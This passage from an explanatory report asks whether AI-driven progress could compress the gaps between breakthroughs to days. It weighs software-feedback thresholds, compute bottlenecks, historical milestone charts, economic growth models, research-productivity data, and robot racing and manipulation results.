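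They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. This makes the product of the three terms about 0.56. With β = 1, each doubling would take about 35 per cent longer than the last.

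This is a very rough calculation. The fourfold figure is what staff believed about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over a period that began when AI was barely useful for research, so the latest index point could easily be worth more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising.

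The threshold itself is no firmer. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to 10-fold a year for all stages together. Research effort is hard to measure too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than before. Putting other values into the same formula moves the threshold to either side of 9 per cent:

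| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 22% |

The finding that the loop is too weak depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The model is more useful for showing what to measure. An AI company could measure how much extra research it gets from each new AI model, and the authors ask companies to publish the data needed for this, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

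### Spurts and narrow progress

Passing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee staying past it. Suppose that training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 per cent, and making it a million times as efficient cuts it by just under 50 per cent. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until someone improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think AI is likely to cause some.

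A spurt can also end because a technique is nearly as good as it can be. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already reach 50 per cent of its maximum speed, further research on those programs can at most double their speed.

A test that METR ran in July 2026 suggests that easy gains can run out quickly. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1 per cent gain in speed. It gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. Cunningham and colleagues add that the agents made progress cheaply at first, but that it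 levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

In the Jones model, this would be a low return on additional effort. But METR tested the AI models on a program that people had already improved dozens of times, where few easy gains were left. The estimate of the human cost came partly from interviews with only two contributors, and the contest has an unusually narrow goal. Newer AI models may also do much better.

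Progress could also speed up in some fields but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities. They expect these to advance in software, games and much of mathematics, because AI can practise on problems where it can check its own answers. Algorithms could then improve at an accelerating rate while medicine and construction carried on roughly as before.

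Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much further gains in algorithmic efficiency help them. If they come to depend on data that no algorithm can supply, each gain would help less than the last. But if a narrow system discovers how to make AI learn from very few examples, broad capabilities could catch up quickly.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If the supply of chips were fixed, a huge number of these systems might spend most of their time waiting for results.

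How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). When σ is high, a researcher who thinks harder can get by with fewer experiments. When it is low, each is nearly useless without more of the other. The difference is enormous, as a standard formula shows if researchers and computing power start out equally important and the number of researchers rises a million-fold:

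| σ | Research output, if computing power stays the same |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 250,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. If companies switch readily from one to the other when prices change, σ is high. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula, but Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes them both, describe the findings as inconclusive. Four companies over eleven years is very little data. None of the companies had a million researchers, so even a good estimate would have to be extrapolated a long way.

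Forethought's reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency also halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The million-fold rise in researchers would then come with a million-fold rise in experiments, and a low σ wouldn't matter. This works if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the newest models, because a company that uses the saved compute to train larger models will need larger experiments as well. Cunningham and colleagues say it's unclear which is the case.

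Forethought makes a similar reply about the months it takes to train each new model, arguing that more efficient training can also be shorter. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use it to make the model more capable. Cutting a three-month training run to one day takes a 90-fold improvement in efficiency.

Some evidence also suggests that better algorithms need more computing power to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and computation. With computation fixed at 100 units, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million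 adds nothing. They also give a reason to doubt that algorithms must depend on computing power in this way. Companies had more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that worked well with more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different ones, as university laboratories with small budgets already do.

In practice the supply of chips is not fixed, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to their condition, so a core loop with a strength of 0.56 would need only another 0.44 from them to cross the threshold. Nobody has good estimates of how strong the economic loops are. They are slower than the software loop because they require new data centres, and at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

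Experiments could do more to settle the dispute than further theory, as Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in their 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

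### Data from autumn 2026

The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress. This is probably the best evidence so far against the bottleneck argument, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

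The investigation's main result, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR was confident that training computation hadn't begun to grow faster, but the definition requires progress to speed up with no growth in computing power or staff. The threshold is a way to judge whether the acceleration will compound. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

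The same rough calculation applies to the staff reports in the investigation. Anthropic's employees rated their productivity gain from its best internal model at about twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 per cent a point, a doubling takes five points, so the reports would put Anthropic past the threshold if the newer model is less than five points better than Mythos 5. This is weak evidence, since METR itself gave the reports very little weight.

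OpenAI's figures show that progress can accelerate sharply without much contribution from the loop. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the company's models' error in predicting unseen code after pretraining but before any further training. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

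OpenAI expects more from the loop soon. Its models began solving open problems in mathematics fairly suddenly, and it thinks many fundamental advances in this first stage of training could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. One reason it gives is that people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. If so, ideas may be easier to find than β implies, at least for an AI that can look everywhere. But the supply of overlooked ideas is finite, so this could be another growth spurt.

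### A century of progress in a decade

The models described so far concern how fast AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the Jones equation to model how fast AI would advance technology in general. It defines a century of progress as a hundred years of improvement at the current rate of 1.25 per cent a year, which would make technology about 3.5 times as productive. It then calculates how much research effort it would take to make that much progress in ten years.

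Because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, speeding up progress tenfold takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort. Ideas would also get harder to find ten times as fast, so to maintain that pace, effort would have to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Research effort would therefore have to reach roughly 600 times today's level (21.5 × 29), which means roughly doubling every year.

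AI could easily exceed this, according to the paper. It estimated in 2025 that the research effort available from AI was growing at least 25-fold a year, because efficiency was improving 10-fold and the computing power for running models was growing 2.5-fold. Even in its conservative scenario, with no software feedback loop and no further growth in training runs, AI effort grows 5-fold a year in the decade after it matches human effort. That would multiply AI effort by ten million and, by the paper's calculation, produce more than 300 years of progress.

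The gaps would not keep shrinking in that scenario, though. If research effort grows 5-fold a year, the equation gives a growth rate that settles at about 50 per cent a year, or 40 times the current rate. A breakthrough that now takes a year would take nine days, and so would the next one. For the gaps to shrink further, research effort would have to grow even faster, and general improvements in technology wouldn't be enough to cause that. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, even if research effort doubled whenever technology did, each doubling of technology would take about three times as long as the last.

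The calculation also treats research as pure thought, although experiments take time and equipment. The paper argues that researchers with vast amounts of time to think would design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, and that there would be a strong incentive to build more laboratories. These replies are reasonable, but they don't include an estimate of how much faster research would become.

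A footnote in the paper tests how much the answer depends on the choice of equation. Following a suggestion from the economist Philip Trammell, it uses one in which extra researchers add almost nothing once all the work that can be done in parallel is covered. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, which is still enough for a century of progress in a decade, but only if ideas don't become harder to find. The paper concedes that if they do, the case is no longer clear.

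They also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average. Even if medicine stood still, large enough advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could still add up to a century's worth of progress. This is true of an average, but most people who hope for a century of progress in a decade are probably hoping for medical advances in particular. The values of λ and β behind all these results describe 1930 to 2015, when people did nearly all of the research.

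## What the historical record of invention shows

People have tried to measure the gaps between past breakthroughs over periods from a few decades to billions of years. If the gaps had been shrinking steadily since long before computers, breakthroughs days apart would continue an old trend. The best-known evidence for such a trend is a chart by Kurzweil.

### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with shorter gaps nearer the present. The gap is about two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and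 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

Kurzweil argued that the line didn't depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan showed the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis had merged thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which fell along a similar line.

Modis, who had collected the lists, thought much less of them. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained that only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied another complete list without dates, so Modis added them. A third list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a fourth came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of thirteen others. There were therefore far fewer than fifteen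 independent sources.

Kurzweil's notes for the chart, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite research papers on fossils and ancient tools. The papers support the dates of the events, but they can't show whether the personal computer belongs on the same list as the first mammals.

### How memory could produce the line

People remember recent events in much more detail than distant ones. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, points out that someone living in 1600 could have listed as many world-changing events from the previous century as we can from the twentieth. Today we might sum up that earlier century as "the Reformation" but list radio, television, flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet separately.

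The post shows that this habit is enough to produce a straight line. Suppose a list maker spreads events evenly along a timeline marked 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. Each event is then k times as old as the next, for some fixed number k, and

gap = age − age ÷ k = age × (1 − 1/k)

So the gap is always the same fraction of the age, which makes a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The spacing doesn't even have to be very regular. Imagine a world in which one major invention has appeared every ten years for 50,000 years, so progress has never accelerated. A complete list would have 5,000 inventions, and the chart would be a flat line at ten years. But a historian who remembers only six of them might produce this list:

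| Invention | Years ago | Years to the next one on the list | Gap ÷ age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 42,000 | 0.84 |
| B | 8,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| C | 3,000 | 2,600 | 0.87 |
| D | 400 | 250 | 0.63 |
| E | 150 | 130 | 0.87 |
| F | 20 | | |

The gap between one invention and the next seems to have shrunk from 42,000 years to 130. The ages of the first five inventions, counted back from the present, differ by a factor of more than 300, but the gap that follows each one is always between 63 and 87 per cent of its age. The difference between 63 and 87 per cent is barely visible on logarithmic axes, so the points look like a straight line. The gap can also never be larger than the age, because the next invention has to come before the present, so recent inventions have small gaps on any such chart.

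A chart made this way will always seem to show history speeding up towards the date it is drawn. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) imagined a historian in 1525 who noted Western printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would total 96 years, and history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber's own list of halving gaps pointed to 2040, though he warned readers that he was born in 1963 and hoped to see the convergence happen.

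The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving then. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument works for any date.)

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present, so he extended it to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should already have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that a chart with two logarithmic axes can't validly be extended, and that this one was only meant to show past acceleration. That defence is reasonable, but it means the chart isn't evidence that future breakthroughs will come days apart.

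### Curves that predict the next milestone

Some researchers think the pattern is real. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took Modis's milestones and found that a simple formula fits them almost perfectly:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

This gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around the year 29. Korotayev notes that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar series from entirely different sources, without knowing of Modis's work.

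The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because selective memory would produce nearly the same pattern. The formula makes the gap proportional to the time remaining until 2029, and so almost proportional to the event's age. Panov's list doesn't rule out selective memory, because he and Modis were contemporaries and would have remembered the same recent events in detail.

Events since the lists were compiled are a better test. Korotayev's formula implies about five milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026, with the rate reaching about one a year by then. Modis now counts only one since 2000, the emergence of AI in 2023. Korotayev said the formula fit the pattern "up until recently", so the shortfall is stronger evidence against extending the formula than against his account of the past.

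Modis had predicted a slowdown, using a bell-shaped curve in which milestones come closer together and then spread out again. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. His curve put the next milestone around 2033, about ten years too late for AI.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, updated the curve and moved the next milestone to about 2050. He acknowledged that memory alone could explain the apparent acceleration. Someone had once told him, for example, that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. But he argued that people are unlikely to have forgotten the greatest events since the Renaissance, which mostly determine the curve. This is plausible, but it leaves only about six events. Modis also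 assumed that all his milestones were equally important, which is hard to check.

### Growth modes

Economic output can show acceleration without anyone choosing milestones, but it isn't a direct measure of technology. Nordmann objected that the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 partly reflects new markets and a finer division of labour.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson found that estimates of world output over two million years fit three periods of roughly steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He then asked what would happen if another jump of similar size occurred.

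| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed, compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the jump is similar | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

Hanson said the data only weakly suggested that a faster growth mode might appear within a century. The 6.3-year doubling time comes from his fitted curve, and actual world output has doubled more slowly. If output currently doubles every 15 years, growth sped up only 60-fold from farming to industry, and the next mode would double output every three weeks to three months.

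This is very little evidence, because three modes contain only two jumps. The figures for prehistory are also rough guesses, based largely on how many people were alive, and the pattern doesn't explain what would cause another jump. It does show that growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so a century of fairly steady growth isn't enough reason to dismiss the possibility of a third jump.

If an industry now has one breakthrough a year and the number of breakthroughs per doubling of the economy stayed the same, a 60-fold jump in the economy's growth rate would shorten the gap between breakthroughs to six days, and a 246-fold jump to a day and a half. But an economy can also double by building more of the same factories, so the number of breakthroughs per doubling might not stay the same.

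### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a jump was approaching. Computing had been getting much cheaper for decades, but cheaper computing speeds up the whole economy only if it replaces enough other things.

Some of his tests concerned what people buy. Suppose productivity grows 50 per cent a year in computing and 1 per cent a year everywhere else. If people spend a tenth of their money on computing, average productivity grows about 5.9 per cent a year. But if computing becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to 2 per cent, average growth drops to about 2 per cent. For growth to accelerate, people have to shift their spending towards the products improving fastest.

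Other tests concerned production. If machines were about to take over from workers, capital owners' share of income should be rising, computers and software should be a growing part of all capital, and productivity growth should be accelerating.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. In particular, productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but slowly enough that he put any singularity about a century or more away.

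These tests are more informative than the milestone charts because they could have shown a takeoff and mostly didn't. But their data predate the recent advances in AI. They would also predict a sudden change poorly, since an economist who ran similar tests on a farming economy would probably have missed the Industrial Revolution until it had begun.

### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts has studied how often a technology leaps far ahead of its previous trend. The most extreme case in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) is explosives. A weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy slightly more than three in the 1930s. A decade later, the same weight of nuclear weapon could destroy about nine thousand.

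Grace expressed this jump as about 6,000 years of progress at the old rate, because the power of explosives had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years and then doubled more than eleven times at once. This figure depends heavily on counting in doublings. If progress is counted in stumps instead, at the old rate of about two extra stumps per 1,100 years, the same jump would have taken several million years.

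The second most interesting case in that early survey was superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1986 a new class of them raised the maximum working temperature by about 150 years' worth of progress at the previous rate.

AI Impacts later examined many more cases and by 2020 had found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one measure. It had looked for cases that seemed likely to be sudden, so ten is not an estimate of how often jumps happen in technology generally. Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Early nuclear weapons, for example, were roughly comparable to conventional bombs in explosive power per dollar.

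These cases weaken any forecast that relies only on a smooth trend, whether fast or slow. But each was a single leap, so they don't show that one leap tends to bring the next one sooner, which would have to happen for breakthroughs to come days apart.

### Counting the hours between AI papers

An early attempt to measure the pace of AI research used arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals publish them. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) calculated the average time between consecutive AI submissions. In 1994 a new paper appeared about every 39 hours. By 2019 one appeared every 0.262 hours, or about 16 minutes, which they described as 148 times faster.

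This calculation adds little to a simple count. Researchers posted 33,396 papers in 2019, and dividing the year's 8,760 hours by that number gives an average of one paper every 0.262 hours. The interval also shrinks when more teams are at work, even if no team produces papers any faster.

Most papers aren't breakthroughs. Tang and colleagues also looked separately at the most-cited fifth and found that the interval between these papers fell from 67 days in 1994 to under ten hours. But a fixed fraction of a growing total grows with it, even if the papers get no better. A fixed standard of quality would have been more useful, although it is hard to define one for papers written 25 years apart.

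Some of the increase must also reflect the growing popularity of preprints, and Tang and colleagues cautioned that their findings describe only this dataset. They also found that new authors were entering the field about 175 times faster in 2019 than in the 1990s, so the number of newcomers had grown at least as much as the number of papers. The shorter intervals therefore don't show that researchers had become faster.

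### Human research productivity

The same problem appears in computer chips. Under Moore's Law, transistor density doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping that pace took more and more people. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

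By this measure, research productivity in chips fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. At today's productivity, a research workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would need about 36 years for one doubling. That figure is a little too high, because a workforce that had stayed that small would have found fewer ideas by now and would still have easier ones left.

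Bloom and colleagues found declines in farming and medicine as well. For the United States economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The Jones model of the economy has a high β because of this decline.

The result depends on defining progress as a percentage growth rate. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. Even with 18 times as many researchers, the number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously. Percentage growth is probably the better measure for forecasting living standards, but the phrase "harder to find" makes the decline sound more absolute than it is.

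Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) offered another explanation. The people best suited to research tend to become researchers first, so a rapidly growing research sector has to recruit people who are less good at it. They estimated that this had lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53 per cent, which means that the same work needs about 1.6 to 2.1 times as many people. That increase is much smaller than the 18-fold rise in research effort on chips, so ideas probably became harder to find as well.

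The explanation matters for what AI could do. A shortage of easy ideas would affect AI too, but a decline in researchers' average ability would not, because the millionth copy of an AI model is as capable as the first.

### Whether papers have become less disruptive

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in the content of research by studying 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted a work as disruptive if later papers cite it but ignore the earlier research it built on, because it seems to have replaced that research, and as consolidating if later papers cite both. The average disruption score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010.

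Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that most of this decline comes from faulty data. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score, because the database can't count later citations to earlier work that it doesn't list. Such records are more common among older papers. When Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared.

Even the original study found that the number of highly disruptive works each year had stayed nearly constant. Average disruptiveness fell because the number of other papers grew so much. If those few works are the breakthroughs, the time between them stayed about the same despite an enormous increase in the number of scientists.

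### Was human progress slowing before AI?

Progress per researcher was almost certainly falling, at least in percentage terms. The decline appears in several very different industries, and it is too large for worse recruitment to explain most of it.

It is less certain that progress as a whole was slowing. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), estimated that the part of American productivity growth usually credited to innovation averaged about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and around 1 per cent or less afterwards. This is fairly good evidence of an economic slowdown in the United States, but the figures also reflect education, regulation and how well statisticians measure new products. Chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate for most of the same period.

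There is no good evidence that breakthroughs themselves had become rarer, since every count depends on which ones people remember and how they define a breakthrough. Human progress most likely stayed roughly steady in some fields and slowed in others, and in both cases it took far more researchers than before. All this evidence predates 2026, when AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics.

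## Robots and people measured at the same tasks

A race measures robots and people in the same unit, and nobody has to decide which advances to count. Robots have recently begun to beat human running records, after getting several times faster in a year. Their progress at handling objects, which most useful work requires, has been slower and much less even.

### Races

In April 2025, the winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later, the winner took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to KIOS's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record*. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds, set by Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda in Lisbon the month before. The robots' winning speed rose 3.2-fold in a year, from 7.9 to 25.1 kilometres an hour, which is equivalent to doubling about every seven months.

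Robots improved almost as fast on the track. 相 (2026), in *Autonomous athletes*, gave the winning times at the first two World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. They appear here with the half-marathon and the men's world records:

| Event | Robots, 2025 | Robots, 2026 | Rise in speed | Implied doubling time | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times | 9 months | 9.58 s (2009) |
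| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 2.3 times | 10 months | 43.03 s (2016) |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 3:26.00 (1998) |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 3.2 times | 7 months | 57:20 (2026) |

Human records improve far more slowly. Jim Hines ran 100 metres in 9.95 seconds in 1968, and Usain Bolt set the record that still stands, 9.58 seconds, in 2009. Speed rose 4 per cent over those 41 years, or 0.09 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take about 750 years to double.

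The robot record, by contrast, fell twice in one week. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, ran 9.39 seconds on 22 August 2026 and 8.86 three days later. It ran 8.64 in the final the next day. Together, these improvements raised the robot's speed by more than twice the percentage that human sprinters gained in those 41 years. But the same model of robot set all three records, and its engineers had presumably done most of the work before the Games opened. Lewis's imaginary company, which releases one large improvement in small pieces, could produce the same pattern.

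### Why the robots gained so much in a year

Two races are not enough to establish a trend. If the winning robots in the half-marathon kept improving at the same rate, the winner would finish in about 16 minutes in 2027, at 80 kilometres an hour, and in five minutes in 2028, at 255 kilometres an hour.

The calculated rate also depends heavily on the first result. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) put the best 100-metre time of 2025 at over 12 seconds, not 21.50. If that is right, speed rose by a factor of no more than 1.5, and the doubling time is roughly two years. Reports of the winning height in the 2026 high jump also disagree. 相 gave it as 3.4 metres, and Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* gave it as 2.88 metres.

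The robots performed very poorly at first. Only six of the 21 robots in the 2025 half-marathon finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winner took 2:40:42, averaging the speed of a slow jog. It followed a human pacer and changed batteries three times, so it probably spent some of that time standing still.

Engineers were also catching up with existing machines, since cars outran people more than a century ago. Powerful motors were already available, and the difficulty was fitting them to two legs and keeping the robot upright. Honor, the smartphone maker behind the 2026 half-marathon winner, gave its robot a liquid-cooling system and 95-centimetre legs modelled on those of elite runners. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* reports that the Beijing centre designed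 Tiangong Ultra specifically for track events, with upgraded joints and a lighter, more streamlined body. An expert in Live Science's article credited the results to mechanical optimisation for a single task.

As Brundage's argument implies, the contest is partly between engineers and athletes, and engineers have much more freedom to change the runner. Sprinters can't lengthen their legs or install a cooling system. Robots also don't tire as people do. The winning robot's average speed was slightly higher over 1,500 metres than over 400, whereas the human record holder's is about a fifth lower.

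About 40 per cent of the robots in the 2026 half-marathon navigated the course autonomously, and people steered the rest (WYSU, 2026). A remote-controlled robot from Honor finished first, in 48:19, but the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 (CGTN, 2026). That raised its time to 57:59 and gave the title to an autonomous robot. People had steered most of the robots in 2025, so an autonomous robot finishing only two minutes behind the best remote-controlled one is also progress that the winning times don't reflect.

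Race conditions are also forgiving. Tiangong Ultra ended its 8.86-second run by hitting a padded barrier and falling over, with sparks coming from its waist. Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the speed a significant milestone but said the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. In November a humanoid robot entered an ultramarathon in Antarctica, but its battery died after about 3 kilometres at −24°C, according to Men's Fitness' *A robot tried an Antarctic ultra. It lasted 3 km* (2026). The human winner ran 100 miles.

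Besides time, engineers compare runners and robots by cost of transport, the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance. Popular Science's *Robot dog runs a marathon faster than the average human* reports that RAIBO2, a four-legged South Korean robot, completed a marathon in 2024 with a cost of transport of 0.25, lower than the average human runner's 0.37. A person steered the robot, which took 4 hours and 20 minutes, more than twice as long as the human record.

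### Handling objects

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, assessed the best available robot for each of 14 practical tasks, whatever its shape. They found that autonomous robots already delivered food and inspected underwater pipes commercially, but most jobs that involve handling objects were still in the laboratory. The results varied enormously with the task and the conditions:

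| Task | Success rate | Speed, compared with a person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | About the same | Fixed arm, in an area without people |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% | 60% | 24 hours on one kind of item |
| Sorting packages | 95% | About a quarter | One-hour demonstration |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | About a fifth | No test on other shoes |
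| Folding harder clothes such as jeans | 75% | A tenth or less | Laboratory results |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, and several other figures are companies' own claims. Success rates are generally highest where the objects are uniform or the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Outside those conditions, robots had barely begun to do many tasks. A robot in Berkeley positioned the planks of a simple IKEA shelf, but a person put in all the screws. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

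Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a slow robot can still be useful. One that works 20 hours a day makes up some of the difference, and a household robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the trouble.

Robots do much worse on a broader measure than in the table. They fail about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to a finding from Stanford's AI Index reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). The company Physical Intelligence reported a 95 per cent success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts. The two figures are consistent because companies choose which tasks to demonstrate and train their robots for them, so their results are a poor guide to performance on the average chore.

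The best evidence of rapid progress comes from a challenge that the roboticist Benjie Holson set in September 2025. He listed 15 household tasks, from opening a door to buttoning and hanging up a shirt, and expected it to be a year or a year and a half before robots could do the hardest. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them in about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, and he now says at least six.

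However, Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded on average only about 52 per cent of the time on these tasks. That is enough to pass the challenge but too unreliable for a robot to wash dishes unsupervised. The number of tasks a robot has done at least once can therefore rise very quickly while the number it can do reliably hardly changes.

### Language models at the controls

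If general-purpose language models could control robots, robots might improve as fast as those models do. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested whether such models could control a range of simulated robots and a real four-legged one.

In one experiment, models directly controlled a simulated robot arm to do simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and force readings from the gripper, but no coordinates for the objects. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5 per cent of its attempts, and several models never succeeded. In a separate test, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

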